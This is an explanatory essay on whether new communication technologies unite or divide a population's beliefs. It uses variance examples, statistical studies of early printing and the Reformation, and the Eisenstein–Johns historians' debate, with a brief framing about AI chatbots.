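# Do new communication technologies fragment or rebuild shared belief? The historical evidence and what it implies for AI

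## What shared belief is and how it can be measured

Most of what people know about the world beyond their own experience reaches them through a technology, such as a printed book, a newspaper, a broadcast or a website. When a new one spreads, it changes which accounts of the world people encounter and who they share them with. Historians, economists and political scientists have asked whether printing, newspapers, radio, television and the internet each made a population's beliefs more or less alike. The same question now applies to AI chatbots.

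Writers on AI often cite the printing press as a precedent, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, treats the press as the classic technology of division because it let Lutherans reach a mass audience and let scholars lay contradictory texts side by side. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, a 2026 magazine essay, stresses that printing also gave countries a standard language and common cultural standards, and predicts that AI will have a similar centralizing effect. Both essays expect chatbots to bring beliefs closer together, but Matthews expects this because he thinks chatbots are unlike print. Someone who accepted Matthews's history but thought AI resembles the press would forecast division. VentureBeat's *Weaving reality or warping it* warns of the same outcome, because answers tailored to each user could leave people unable to agree on basic facts.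 The forecasts therefore depend partly on what print did. Using print as a base rate (the frequency of an outcome in comparable past cases) first requires defining "united" and "divided".

### Agreement, truth and trust in common sources

A mediation technology is one through which people learn about the world, such as print, radio, social media or chatbots. Shared belief is agreement across a population on what is true and on which sources can settle a dispute. Fragmentation occurs when groups disagree more or lose sources they all accept. Consolidation occurs when a population agrees more, whether or not the belief agreed on is true. Matthews similarly distinguishes "diverging" from "converging" media but places each technology in only one category, whereas a single technology can fragment and consolidate belief at the same time.

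A widely shared belief can be inaccurate, though people often confuse agreement with truth. American network television in the 1960s is an example. Matthews, drawing on the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, reports that 90 percent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour in the mid-1960s were tuned to one of three network newscasts. Those newscasts relied heavily on official sources and presented a narrow range of opinion. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Viewers shared a great deal, including a slanted picture of events. The essay in The Argument concedes that with AI, too, a shared reality need not be a true one.

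Trust in common sources is distinct from agreement. Two neighbors who disagree about a boundary can both accept that the land register settles it. Another pair can agree about the boundary even though each relies on someone the other considers a liar. A survey of opinions would rate the second pair as more united, yet they have no common source to settle their next dispute. On the social network X, users who disagree about a claim now often ask Grok, the site's chatbot, to rule on it. They are attempting to use a common source, although Matthews notes that asking the chatbot does not commit anyone to accepting its answer.

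### A numerical example

Suppose two regions have three people each, and we score each person's view of a disputed question on a ten-point scale. At first, each region has one person at 2, one at 5 and one at 8. After a new technology arrives, the people in region A move to 2, 3 and 4, and the people in region B move to 6, 7 and 8.

The usual measure of spread is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For groups of equal size it splits exactly into two parts:

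total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the groups' means

At the start both regions average 5. The six squared distances from 5 are 9, 0, 9, 9, 0 and 9, which average 6, and none of that comes from a difference between the regions. Afterwards the squared distances are 9, 4, 1, 1, 4 and 9, which average 4.67. The regional means are now 3 and 7, each 2 points from the overall mean, so the difference between the regions accounts for 2 squared, or 4, of the 4.67.

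| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Views in region A | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Views in region B | 2, 5, 8 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Variance within regions | 6 | 0.67 |
| Variance between regions | 0 | 4 |
| Total variance | 6 | 4.67 |

On average, two people from the same region used to differ by 4 points and now differ by 1.33, while two people from different regions used to differ by 2.67 points and now differ by 4. A historian could therefore correctly report that print united people after studying one region, or that it divided them after comparing the regions.

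If the correct answer in this example was 5, a third of the population held it at the start and nobody holds it afterwards, even though total disagreement fell. The result also depends on how the researcher draws the groups. If the two people who began at 2 were farmers, the two at 5 merchants and the two at 8 priests, a researcher who grouped them by occupation would have found all 6 points of the original variance between groups. A claim that a technology "polarized" or "united" a society is therefore incomplete until it names the groups. Variance also doesn't measure which sources people trust.

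### Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1600

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz, in western Germany, around 1450. Printers in China had movable type by the eleventh century. According to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Gutenberg's method stayed a near-secret for decades. Good type needed a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. The printers who carried the craft across Europe were almost all Germans, most of whom had learned it from Gutenberg's circle or its former apprentices. By 1500 they had set up presses in 60 of the 100 largest cities, but in only 205 cities overall, about 11 percent of those in the historical record.

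Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, made the standard estimates of how many books Western Europe produced. Tentotwo's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011), a chart of their data, gives these totals:

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 million |
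| 17th | no estimate | 532 million |
| 18th | no estimate | 984 million |

Printers produced about 3 million books in 1550, according to Our World in Data, more than scribes had copied in the entire fourteenth century. Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023) reports that scribes were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when the Gutenberg Bible appeared, and that their output kept rising for another couple of decades before it collapsed.

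These totals are uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, Buringh and Van Zanden started from the manuscripts that survive and made many corrections for those that were lost. For printed books, they counted titles in library catalogs and multiplied by an assumed print run, which rises from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500. They made no allowance for editions with no surviving copies, so the printed figures are probably too low. Other counts differ, but no plausible correction would remove the jump. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, repeats an older estimate of nearly 8 million printed books by 1500, and Houston (2011), in *Literacy*, suggests 150 to 200 million for the sixteenth century.

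Book prices fell steeply, though estimates vary by place and method. Dittmar estimates a fall of two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and cites a separate estimate of 75 percent for England by 1530. The early English data are thin, with only 32 surviving price quotations from before 1450. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold, in LSE Business Review, found that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, which compounds to about 91 percent over a hundred years. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) uses their data to compare prices with wages, and reports that the price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's.

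Part of that fall in price came from changes in the books. When Dittmar and Seabold adjust for content, illustrations and format, the yearly decline shrinks to 1.7 percent, or about 82 percent over a century. The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (2025), argues that printing rewarded shorter and simpler books for poorer, less literate buyers, and that printers avoided direct competition by offering different titles. The wider choice of titles may matter more for shared belief than the lower price, because it gives readers more ways to differ, whereas cheap copies of the same few books would tend to give them more in common.

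Few Europeans could read the first printed books. Houston estimates that under 10 percent of men, and hardly any women, could write at the end of the Middle Ages. Hicks (2025), in *Literacy Rates in Early Modernity*, quotes the economic historian Robert Allen's figure of fewer than 10 percent literate in 1500. More people could read than write, though nobody knows how many more. Those who could do neither still heard sermons and listened to friends reading aloud. Language narrowed the readership further, because 72 percent of the books printed before 1501 were in Latin, which perhaps one or two Europeans in a hundred had the schooling to use. Those few formed a single public across the continent. As printers turned to German, French and English, they reached far more people, but these readers formed separate publics that could not read one another's books.

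Our World in Data's literacy figures for 1451 to 1800 can't be used to test whether literacy rose where books became plentiful. *Literacy rate* notes that they come from Buringh and Van Zanden, who inferred literacy from book production and prices, so a match between the two series would result from how the literacy figures were calculated.

### Later technologies

- 1605: Johann Carolus starts a weekly in Strasbourg that most historians count as the first printed newspaper.
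- 1920s: Regular radio broadcasting begins in the United States and Europe.
- 1950s: Television news reaches a mass audience, in the United States through three networks.
- 1980: CNN opens as the first round-the-clock cable news channel.
- 1991: The World Wide Web opens to the public.
- 2004 to 2006: Facebook and Twitter launch.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text). By early 2026, according to The Argument, it had roughly 900 million weekly users.

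### Natural experiments and instrumental variables

If beliefs changed after a technology arrived, something else may have changed them. Printers preferred to settle in large towns, which differed from small ones in many other ways, so a plain comparison of places with and without a press can mislead. Rubin finds that European cities with a press by 1500 were *less* likely than other cities to turn Protestant, but this negative link disappears after accounting for each city's population and political status.

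A natural experiment is a study that uses an accident of history or geography to compare people who got a technology with similar people who did not. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) illustrates this with a study of schooling by Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger. American pupils may leave school at 16 or 17, depending on the state, but everyone born in the same calendar year starts on the same date. Those born in January can therefore leave with less schooling than those born in December. People don't choose when they are born, so if those born early in the year also earn less as adults, less schooling is the likely reason. Angrist and Krueger found that an extra year of school raised earnings by about 9 percent.

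The birth date in that study is an instrumental variable: a factor that affects who gets the treatment but is assumed to affect the outcome in no other way. For early printing the usual instrument is a city's distance from Mainz. Because the craft was semi-secret and spread outward with the people who knew it, nearby cities tended to get presses sooner. Dittmar used this to ask whether presses made cities grow, and the core of the calculation is a division:

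effect of a press on growth = (effect of distance on growth) ÷ (effect of distance on having a press)

In a sample of 410 cities, a city about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500 and grew by 0.03 less, on a logarithmic scale, between 1500 and 1600. Dividing 0.03 by 0.06 gives an estimated effect of a press on growth of 0.5. Using unrounded numbers, Dittmar gets 0.58, or 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century.

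The estimate depends on the assumption that a city's distance from Mainz affected its growth only through printing. Dittmar tested this where the data allowed. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth between 1400 and 1500, before presses could have had much effect, or which cities had a university in 1450. The same calculation using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg gave no significant result. These checks support the assumption, but no test can rule out every other way distance could have mattered. Rubin points out a similar problem with distance from Wittenberg, which other economists have used as an instrument to study the effects of Protestantism. To the extent that it correlates with distance from Mainz, it may partly reflect the spread of printing. Rubin thinks it unlikely to reflect printing alone, in part because the two towns are 250 miles apart.

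Another limit, which Angrist and Guido Imbens worked out in the 1990s, is that an instrument can be used to estimate the effect only on those whose behavior it changed. Two professors at the Sorbonne brought the first press to Paris, which would probably have had one at almost any distance from Mainz. The estimate therefore applies to cities where distance determined whether they got a press, and these may have gained unusually much or little from it. That could be one reason why Dittmar's figure of 0.58 is about three times the 0.19 from an ordinary comparison with statistical controls.

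City growth does not measure belief. To study belief, historians read what printers, scholars and churchmen left behind, and economists compare the religion of cities or analyze the contents of surviving books. For newspapers and broadcasting, researchers can use accidents such as which towns a radio signal reached. For the internet, they have opinion surveys and field experiments that pay people to leave a platform for some weeks. The evidence is coarser for older technologies. A modern survey can measure disagreement both within and between groups, but for 1530 a researcher may know only which church a city had adopted, which hides any disagreement within the city.

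## What historians say print did to knowledge

The most influential account of how printing changed European thought is Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Eisenstein complained that everyone agreed printing had great consequences but nobody would say what they were. She had tried out her answer eleven years earlier in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), where she called her speculations "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky." According to Williams's *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004), the 1979 book is mainly about Latin-reading professionals in a few regions of Western Europe. Eisenstein wanted historians to count printing among the causes of the Reformation and of modern science, and she rejected explanations that rest on a single cause.

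### More copies, identical copies, lasting copies

Eisenstein's argument starts from the sudden rise in the number of books. She was most interested in its effect on individual scholars, who could now afford many different books and keep them in one room. Scholars who might once have spent a career writing commentaries on a single text began comparing texts and found that their authorities disagreed. Slides from Lane Community College's *Elizabeth Eisenstein Features of Print Culture* (2017) quote her as saying that print made "divergent traditions more difficult to reconcile."

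Print also multiplied mistakes. Printers reissued second-century maps although sailors had long used more accurate hand-drawn charts, which few other people had seen. In 1463 the Florentine scholar Marsilio Ficino translated a collection of mystical writings that readers credited to an ancient Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more afterwards. Isaac Casaubon did not show until the early seventeenth century that the writings dated from about the third century AD. Eisenstein used this case herself. She claimed that access to many conflicting maps and texts gave scholars both a reason to sort them out and the means to do it, not that print spread the truth.

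Her second step is standardization. Readers in different cities could look at the same map, diagram or page number and discuss it in their letters. Early printers were careless, and Eisenstein granted that copies of a single edition often differed. But printers also published lists of errata, which are useful only if most copies have the same mistake in the same place. Nobody could have issued such a list for a manuscript, because every copy had its own mistakes. In 1631 a London edition of the Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the authorities fined the printers. No scribe could have spread one error so widely, and print could spread a scholar's correction just as far.

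The third step, and possibly the most important in Eisenstein's view, is fixity, her term for print's power to preserve a text and reproduce it in identical copies. Manuscripts burned, rotted or changed a little each time someone copied them. In 1417 the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript, since lost, of *On the Nature of Things*, Lucretius's poem about a pagan philosophy of atoms. The poem's survival depended on a copy until 1473, when a printer issued the first edition. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. Once scholars no longer had to keep rescuing old knowledge, they could add to it. Working Library's *Typographical fixity* quotes a passage that calls fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning."

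### Why churches would divide and astronomers advance

Eisenstein used the same features of print to explain both a lasting religious split and a growing body of shared science. Print could have both effects because religious and scientific readers used their books differently.

The medieval church had condemned heresies and mended schisms many times. Eisenstein described these divisions as lines that earlier generations had "repeatedly traced, erased, retraced." After print, a condemnation or excommunication stayed on record in hundreds of copies, and each precedent became harder to break. Kings also gave local firms the right to print service books for their national clergies. Churchmen had overseen the scribes who copied these books, and moving the work to laymen under royal authority loosened the clergy's ties to Rome.

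Print also repeated the same material, an effect Eisenstein called "amplification and reinforcement." Protestant writers quoted the Bible in their own language, so their readers met the same verses in many kinds of books, far more often than Catholic readers did. Some families owned only catechisms, tracts and Bibles, so cheap print did not lead them to compare differing texts.

Language had a similar effect. Summarizing the printing historian S. H. Steinberg, Eisenstein wrote that printers "fortified language walls" between groups and "homogenized what was within them." She used the word "atomize" to describe the effect on Western Christendom. By this account, disagreement fell within groups and grew between them, as in the earlier example of the two regions.

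Astronomers were checking their books against the sky. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had written that the data available to astronomers did not change in a revolutionary way until half a century after Copernicus's death in 1543. Eisenstein replied that printers had changed what data readers could get during Copernicus's lifetime. Old tables and star catalogs came back into circulation, later astronomers produced better ones, and those stayed available for others to correct.

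The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe fits this argument well. The dates below come from Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*. The Alfonsine tables, computed in the thirteenth century from Ptolemy's Earth-centered theory, were first printed in 1483. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published a rival set, the Prutenic tables, based on Copernicus. Tycho's family had sent him to Leipzig to study law. According to a biography from the University of St Andrews, he spent his savings on both sets of tables and two competing forecasts of planetary positions, and worked on astronomy while his tutor slept. On May 1, 1564, aged 17, he made his first recorded comparison of the two theories with his own observations of Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe and Astronomical Tables* cites his later recollection that neither set had matched the planets, and producing better tables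 became the main aim of his career.

The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose *L'Apparition du livre* (1958) was the standard survey of the early book trade, concluded that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new theories. In print's first century, printers reissued old texts faster than new ones, and Copernicus's book had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein answered that Reinhold's tables had carried Copernicus's work to many people who never opened the book. Tycho's purchases support that answer, although using a table does not require believing the theory behind it. In *The Book of Nature Transformed* (2013), a chapter in the abridged edition, Eisenstein also conceded that quacks exploited print more eagerly than professional scientists, who often kept their work from the press.

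### Johns on piracy and trust

In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the historian of science Adrian Johns denied that printing inherently fixed texts. He studied how people made, sold and judged printed books, mostly in seventeenth-century London. He found that printers pirated and altered books and that readers often distrusted them. Williams quotes him as arguing that if printed texts preserved knowledge, the cause was "printing put to use in particular ways."

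Johns also used Tycho as an example, but as an author, whose *Astronomiae instauratae mechanica* described his instruments and methods. Hemenway (2009), an astronomer at the University of Texas, notes that Tycho printed fewer than 100 copies in 1598 on his own press. He had them delivered to noblemen and universities, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. By controlling the writing, printing and distribution, he avoided the problems of the ordinary book trade. Few astronomers could afford this. Johns reports that unauthorized publishers copied Galileo's drawings of the moon quickly and badly and sold them across Europe. Isaac Newton had to watch a printer who was more interested in pirated almanacs and pornography than in the *Principia*.

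Publishers had little financial reason to do better. The University of Cambridge's *Early Modern Books* notes that high standards did not always pay, and that the best-selling new astronomical works were calendars and almanacs. Tables were also awkward to print. This matters for the young Tycho because a reader who finds that a planet's position differs from the table has to decide whether the error is in the theory or the printing.

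In Johns's account, people made such decisions by judging one another. A London reader could learn something about a book from where it was sold, since reputable booksellers clustered around St Paul's and illicit titles turned up in outlying districts. The Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned the right to each title. The Royal Society, founded in 1660 to promote experiments, modeled its own procedures on the Company's. Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes with long quotations, reports that the Society entered discoveries in a register with a name and date, and asked selected fellows to read new books and report back. Other members then relied on those fellows' judgment. Copyright and the scientific journal gradually grew out of such arrangements.

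His most striking case is the history of printing itself. In 1588 a Dutch chronicle stated that Laurens Coster of Haarlem had invented printing and that Johann Fust, Gutenberg's business partner, had stolen the secret. The source was an old man who said he had been Coster's servant. In the 1660s Richard Atkyns, an English royalist, told a version in which the king had paid to bring a workman named Corsellis from Haarlem to Oxford. If that was true, printing and the right to license it belonged to the Crown. Atkyns cited a manuscript at Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Antiquarians looked for it, travelers went to Haarlem for evidence, and the story was becoming orthodoxy in England. It collapsed only after a French bookseller, Antoine Augustin Renouard, examined the manuscript of the Dutch chronicle and found that the Coster passage had been emphatically crossed out and that the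 printer had ignored the deletion.

Here print preserved a false text perfectly well. Fixity lets readers be confident that they are all looking at the same words, but it gives them no reason to believe those words. Johns is right that readers' confidence that a text was true came from people and their procedures.

### The exchange of 2002

Anthony Grafton, a historian of scholarship, had already criticized Eisenstein from the other side. In a 1980 review quoted in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, he objected that she underrated manuscripts. He argued that before print, some texts had already circulated in stable form and scholars had built large, varied libraries. Print also hardly changed the author's part in publishing, which was to prepare a fair copy and hand it to a scribe or printer. Grafton also pointed out that she had worked from other historians' books rather than archives, and he thought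 her facts were sometimes "pulled out of shape" by the force of her argument.

In February 2002 Grafton introduced a debate between Eisenstein and Johns in the *American Historical Review*. Eisenstein went first, with *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002). According to Williams, she called Johns's book impressive and said they agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. But she accused him of treating the move from manuscript to print as inconsequential. In her view he had also conflated the arrival of printing shops in the fifteenth century with the industrial presses of four centuries later, which changed the printing revolution "beyond all recognition."

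Johns replied in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) that he too considered the start of print culture one of the most important episodes in Western history. He said he wanted to supplement her book and acknowledge print's importance "in a different way," but he still thought her approach had shortcomings that its own methods could not easily fix. He did not soften much afterwards. In a review of a 2003 book by the bibliographer David McKitterick, he described the idea of a Gutenberg revolution as "apparently intuitive, and hard to dislodge."

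Eisenstein and Johns disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Eisenstein compared early printed books with manuscripts, while much of Johns's evidence shows how far they fell short of modern books. Both can be right. To refute her claim about copying, Johns would have to show that printed editions varied about as much as manuscripts did, and a list of piracies doesn't show that. Grafton's objection is stronger on this point because it concerns the manuscripts. If some of them were already stable, print made less difference for those texts. It made the most difference for tables, maps and diagrams, which are easy to get wrong when copying by hand.

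### Forms, nations and the Reformation

Peter Stallybrass, a scholar of early modern books, thinks both sides are wrong to focus on books. In his view, printing had even more revolutionary effects than Eisenstein claimed, but books were not the main cause. Printers spent much of their time on single sheets, many of them blank forms to be filled in by hand. Gutenberg interrupted work on his Bible to print 2,000 indulgences, certificates in which the Church remitted penalties for sin, with gaps for the buyer's name and the date. In 1499 and 1500, a printer for the monastery of Montserrat in Spain produced 142,950 indulgences. Cardinal Wolsey later used similar forms to collect taxes for Henry VIII.

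Johns's case against fixity does little to weaken this argument, since a form doesn't need a trusted author or a perfect text. But counting sheets measures how much printers produced and gives little evidence of what anyone believed. Stallybrass also cites a British survey of 1907 in which books made up only 14 percent of the value of printed goods. Using evidence from the industrial age to interpret the fifteenth century is open to the complaint that Eisenstein made about Johns. The link to belief is clearer in Germany, where printers mass-produced the indulgences that provoked Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses in 1517, and then printed the protest as well.

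Historians have long disagreed about how much the Reformation owed to print. The historian A. G. Dickens called Lutheranism "from the first the child of the printed book" and estimated that Luther's first thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Eisenstein quotes him on both points at the start of *Western Christendom Disrupted* (2013), another chapter of the abridged edition. Dickens contrasted Luther with the Waldensians and the followers of John Wycliffe, earlier dissenters who had no press. Febvre and Martin thought it ridiculous to call the Reformation the child of the press. They doubted that a book on its own had ever changed anyone's mind, and thought that books mainly gave arguments to people who were already converted and encouraged those who were hesitating.

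Dickens's comparison is suggestive, but the earlier movements differed from Luther's in other ways, including how many princes protected them. First Things' *The Typographical Reformation* accepts Eisenstein's view that Protestants were the first religious movement to exploit the press fully, but also shows how much depended on local rulers. When the scholar Sebastian Castellio offended the ministers of Geneva, he moved to Basel, became a professor of Greek and published attacks on Calvin with little interference. Print would still have had a large effect in Febvre and Martin's version. A movement lasts longer when its members have better arguments and hesitate less, and the churches grow further apart even if reading converts few people. Economists have since tried to measure print's effect by comparing cities.

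In *Imagined Communities* (1983), the political scientist Benedict Anderson argued that print helped unite people into nations. He called a nation imagined because its members think of one another as fellows even though they will never meet most of the others. In his account, printers who had sold all the Latin books they could turned to the larger market of people who read only their own language. To reach enough buyers, they needed a form of French or German that speakers of many dialects could follow. Those readers gradually became aware of one another. Newspapers strengthened this awareness, since each reader knew that thousands of strangers were reading the same pages that morning.

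Eisenstein had made a similar point in 1968, when she wrote that printed primers tied a child's language to a homeland. Anderson's version also explains why consolidation and fragmentation went together, since each new national public was a piece of the old Latin-reading one. He credited "print-capitalism" rather than the press alone, because it took businessmen looking for buyers to push printing into the common languages. Spanish America is hard to explain by language, since its readers shared one printed language with each other and with Spain but still formed many separate nations. Anderson attributed this to the colonial administrative districts, each with its own officials and newspapers, an explanation that relies more on institutions than on the press.

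### What follows if one of them is right

Eisenstein attributes the effects of print to what the press does. If she is right, any technology that makes cheap, identical and lasting copies should push a society in similar directions, and the sixteenth century can serve as a precedent for later machines. Johns attributes the effects to guilds, registers, learned societies and habits of reading, so on his view a similar machine could have quite different results in a society without them. He recommended studying places where the consequences of printing looked different, and those places offer the most direct test of the two views.

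Eisenstein did not set out to find a precedent. In her *Afterword* (2012) to the second abridged edition, she recalls that the photocopier was the new technology on her mind when she finished the original book. A photocopier makes identical copies, but a chatbot may give two people different words in answer to the same question. On her account, the press is therefore a weaker precedent for chatbots than it first appears, because she attributes most of the press's effects to identical copies. Johns would give less weight to the physical likeness between the technologies. On his view, a forecaster should ask who checks a chatbot's answers and why anyone trusts the checkers.

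Eisenstein and Johns disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Eisenstein's best evidence concerns what people could not do before print, such as issue a list of errata that applied to a whole edition, while Johns's concerns what print did not guarantee. The press may have been necessary for cumulative science but not sufficient. For forecasting, that is closer to Johns's position, because we can know that a new technology makes something possible without knowing whether or when it will happen.

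Eisenstein and Johns both relied on narrative, which can show how a cause led to an effect. Tycho's purchases, for example, show that printed tables led one person to doubt both theories. Narrative can also refute a sweeping claim, and the Coster story is enough to disprove the idea that print by itself made knowledge reliable. But narrative can't show how common either case was. Far more students may have copied out horoscopes than compared two tables. And because historians choose their examples, Eisenstein and Johns could each use the same astronomer to support their own argument.

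A narrative also cannot show what would have happened without the press. Eisenstein's account comes closest to a comparison when it cites Steinberg's survey of small languages. Languages with a few printed primers, catechisms or Bibles in the sixteenth century tended to survive as literary languages, while those without tended to disappear. Welsh had a complete printed Bible by 1588 and is still spoken, while Cornish had none and died out as a community language by about 1800. But Welsh also had far more speakers, which gave printers a reason to use it and would have helped it survive anyway. Eisenstein acknowledged that other factors might have contributed in some cases. A researcher needs a natural experiment to separate them from the effect of print.

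## Printing, the Reformation and witch trials: studies of cities

Martin Luther was a friar and professor of theology at Wittenberg, a small university town in Saxony, when he wrote the Ninety-Five Theses in 1517. He first circulated them privately, but printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon issued their own editions. Much of his later work spread the same way. Germany had no copyright and moving goods was expensive, so printers rarely shipped pamphlets far, and printers in other towns reprinted them instead. Rubin stresses this local reprinting because it meant that people in or near a city with a press could get Luther's writings much more cheaply than people elsewhere.

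A typical pamphlet had about eight pages, which made it cheap and easy to hide. People often read pamphlets aloud in public, so authors wrote with listeners in mind. Broadsheets, single sheets with a caricature of the pope and a short text, reached people who could not read. Peddlers recited the titles to attract buyers, and a literate bystander could usually explain the rest. In 1522 Luther published a translation of the New Testament in everyday German.

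Rubin used the German pamphlets in the Bavarian State Library to check whether the cities that printed religious pamphlets were the ones that changed religion. Of the German-speaking cities that printed any between 1517 and 1530, 43 percent were Protestant by 1530, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The gap could easily be due to chance, and it had disappeared by 1600. Augsburg, which was still officially Catholic, printed the most pamphlets before 1530, and Ingolstadt, a Catholic university town, printed the most between 1560 and 1600. The library's collection may overrepresent Bavaria, where Ingolstadt lies, but by then Catholics were clearly using the press as well.

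### Rubin's comparison of cities

Pamphlet counts are weak evidence that printing helped spread the Reformation, because printers produced what local buyers already wanted. Rubin's main analysis instead uses presses that were running by 1500, seventeen years before Luther's theses, so they cannot have been set up to print his work.

His data cover 756 cities in Central and Western Europe, of which 178 had a press by 1500. For each city he recorded whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600, along with other things that might have affected the outcome. These included its population, whether it had a university or a bishop, whether it lay on water and whether it belonged to the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns. He also noted who ruled it, since "free imperial" cities governed themselves and answered only to the emperor. Finally, he measured its distance from Wittenberg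 and from Zurich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement.

The main calculations exclude Spain, Italy, England and several other countries because every city within each country had the same religion, so they can't help explain why cities differed. Most of the remaining cities were in the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of princely states, church lands and free cities that covered Germany and some of its neighbors.

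Cities with a press by 1500, compared with otherwise similar cities without one:

| | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in the comparison | 200 | 361 | 316 |
| Extra chance of being Protestant, with ordinary statistical controls | 0.1 points | 9.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Extra chance, using distance from Mainz as an instrument | 52.1 points | 43.6 points | 28.7 points |
| Approximate 95 percent range for the instrument's estimate | 33 to 71 | 19 to 68 | 1 to 56 |

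The instrument works much as it did in Dittmar's study of city growth. In the 1530 sample, a city about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 18 percentage points less likely to have a press. An effect of 52 points implies that the more distant city was also about 9 points less likely to be Protestant, since 52% of 18 is about 9. Rubin's method is more complicated, because a city either was or was not Protestant, but he reports that this calculation nearly holds.

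With ordinary controls, the press has no estimated effect in 1530 and a modest one later, whereas with the instrument, its estimated effect is very large in 1530 and then shrinks.

Rubin prefers to use distance from Mainz as an instrument for whether a city had a press, because the Church was one of the printers' best early customers. Cities with many clergy attracted presses but were slower to abandon Rome, so a direct comparison of cities with and without presses understates how much printing helped Luther. Controlling for whether a city had a bishop removes part of this bias, but nobody has figures for how many people in each city could read in 1450 or how much influence the local clergy had. The instrument avoids the problem if distance from Mainz was unrelated to both. The bias should have been largest in 1530, when the Church was best placed to slow the Reformation, and the estimates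 with and without the instrument differ most for that year.

This explanation is plausible, but it means the 1530 result depends entirely on the instrument. Like Dittmar's, the estimate applies to places where distance determined whether they got a press, and Rubin notes that these were mainly small towns. It provides little evidence about Cologne or Nuremberg, which were large enough to attract printers regardless of distance.

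### Why the effect may have faded

Rubin suggests that early presses mattered most when Protestant ideas were new. More cities acquired presses during the sixteenth century, so having had one in 1500 became less of an advantage. Rulers played a larger role, and the Counter-Reformation, the Catholic Church's campaign to reform itself and win back territory, began in the 1540s. Several Austrian cities that had turned Protestant by 1560 were Catholic again by 1600.

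Leipzig shows how much a ruler could matter. Its printers produced more surviving editions in the 1490s than those of any other German-speaking city, but it was still Catholic in 1530 because Duke George of Saxony opposed Luther. When George died in 1539, his brother succeeded him and introduced the Reformation. Rulers also influenced one another. Cantoni (2011), in *Adopting a New Religion*, found that territories and cities of the Empire were much more likely to adopt Protestantism if they were closer to Wittenberg. His explanation is that a lord who introduced the new faith could face legal punishment, and was safer if powerful neighbors had already introduced it.

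The cities without early presses were also catching up. The Protestant share of German-speaking cities rose from 33 percent in 1530 to 71 percent in 1600. The gap between cities with and without an early press could therefore have narrowed even if print mattered as much as ever to the Reformation as a whole. A pamphlet that started a movement in one city might have led neighboring cities to convert thirty years later, and this would appear in Rubin's comparison as a smaller effect of the press.

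The fading is also uncertain. The ranges in the table overlap widely, although Rubin found a broadly similar pattern when he used the same cities in all three years. For 1600, a standard test gives no firm reason to prefer the instrument's estimate of 28.7 points to the ordinary estimate of 11.0. When Rubin tried another statistical method, the estimate for that year turned negative, though not significantly so. The abstract of his 2014 article puts the effect by 1600 at "at minimum 29 percentage points", but "at minimum" seems too confident because the working paper's estimate for that year was so imprecise.

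### Did distance from Mainz matter only through printing?

Rubin's large estimates depend on this assumption, as Dittmar's did. Rubin tested it by checking whether distance from Mainz predicted anything else that might have made a city Protestant. Distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city governed itself, had a bishop, lay on water or belonged to the Hanseatic League. It also did not predict the city's distance from Wittenberg once he controlled for region and his other variables.

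Dittmar found that cities closer to Mainz grew faster in the sixteenth century, but one of Rubin's checks, on a smaller sample, found no clear relationship between distance from Mainz and growth in that century. This result helps Rubin's argument, because a growing city might have been more open to new ideas with or without a press. The two findings seem to conflict, although the samples differ and Rubin's estimate for growth is imprecise.

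Mainz was also the seat of Archbishop Albert of Brandenburg, who was one of the princes who elected the emperor and had authorized the sale of indulgences that Luther attacked in 1517. People closer to Mainz may have resented the archbishop more or feared him more, and either would violate the assumption. Rubin compares cities mostly within the same region of the Empire, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

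A more general difficulty is that cities affected one another. A town near Mainz was more likely to have its own press, but also to have neighbors with presses, whose pamphlets could reach it within a day. Rubin's method attributes the whole advantage to the town's own press. He partly dealt with this by counting a city as having a press if there was one within 10 or 20 miles, and got similar results, though distance from Mainz then predicted access to a press less well. If conversion also spread from neighbor to neighbor, as Cantoni argues, the estimate for a single press probably includes some of that effect.

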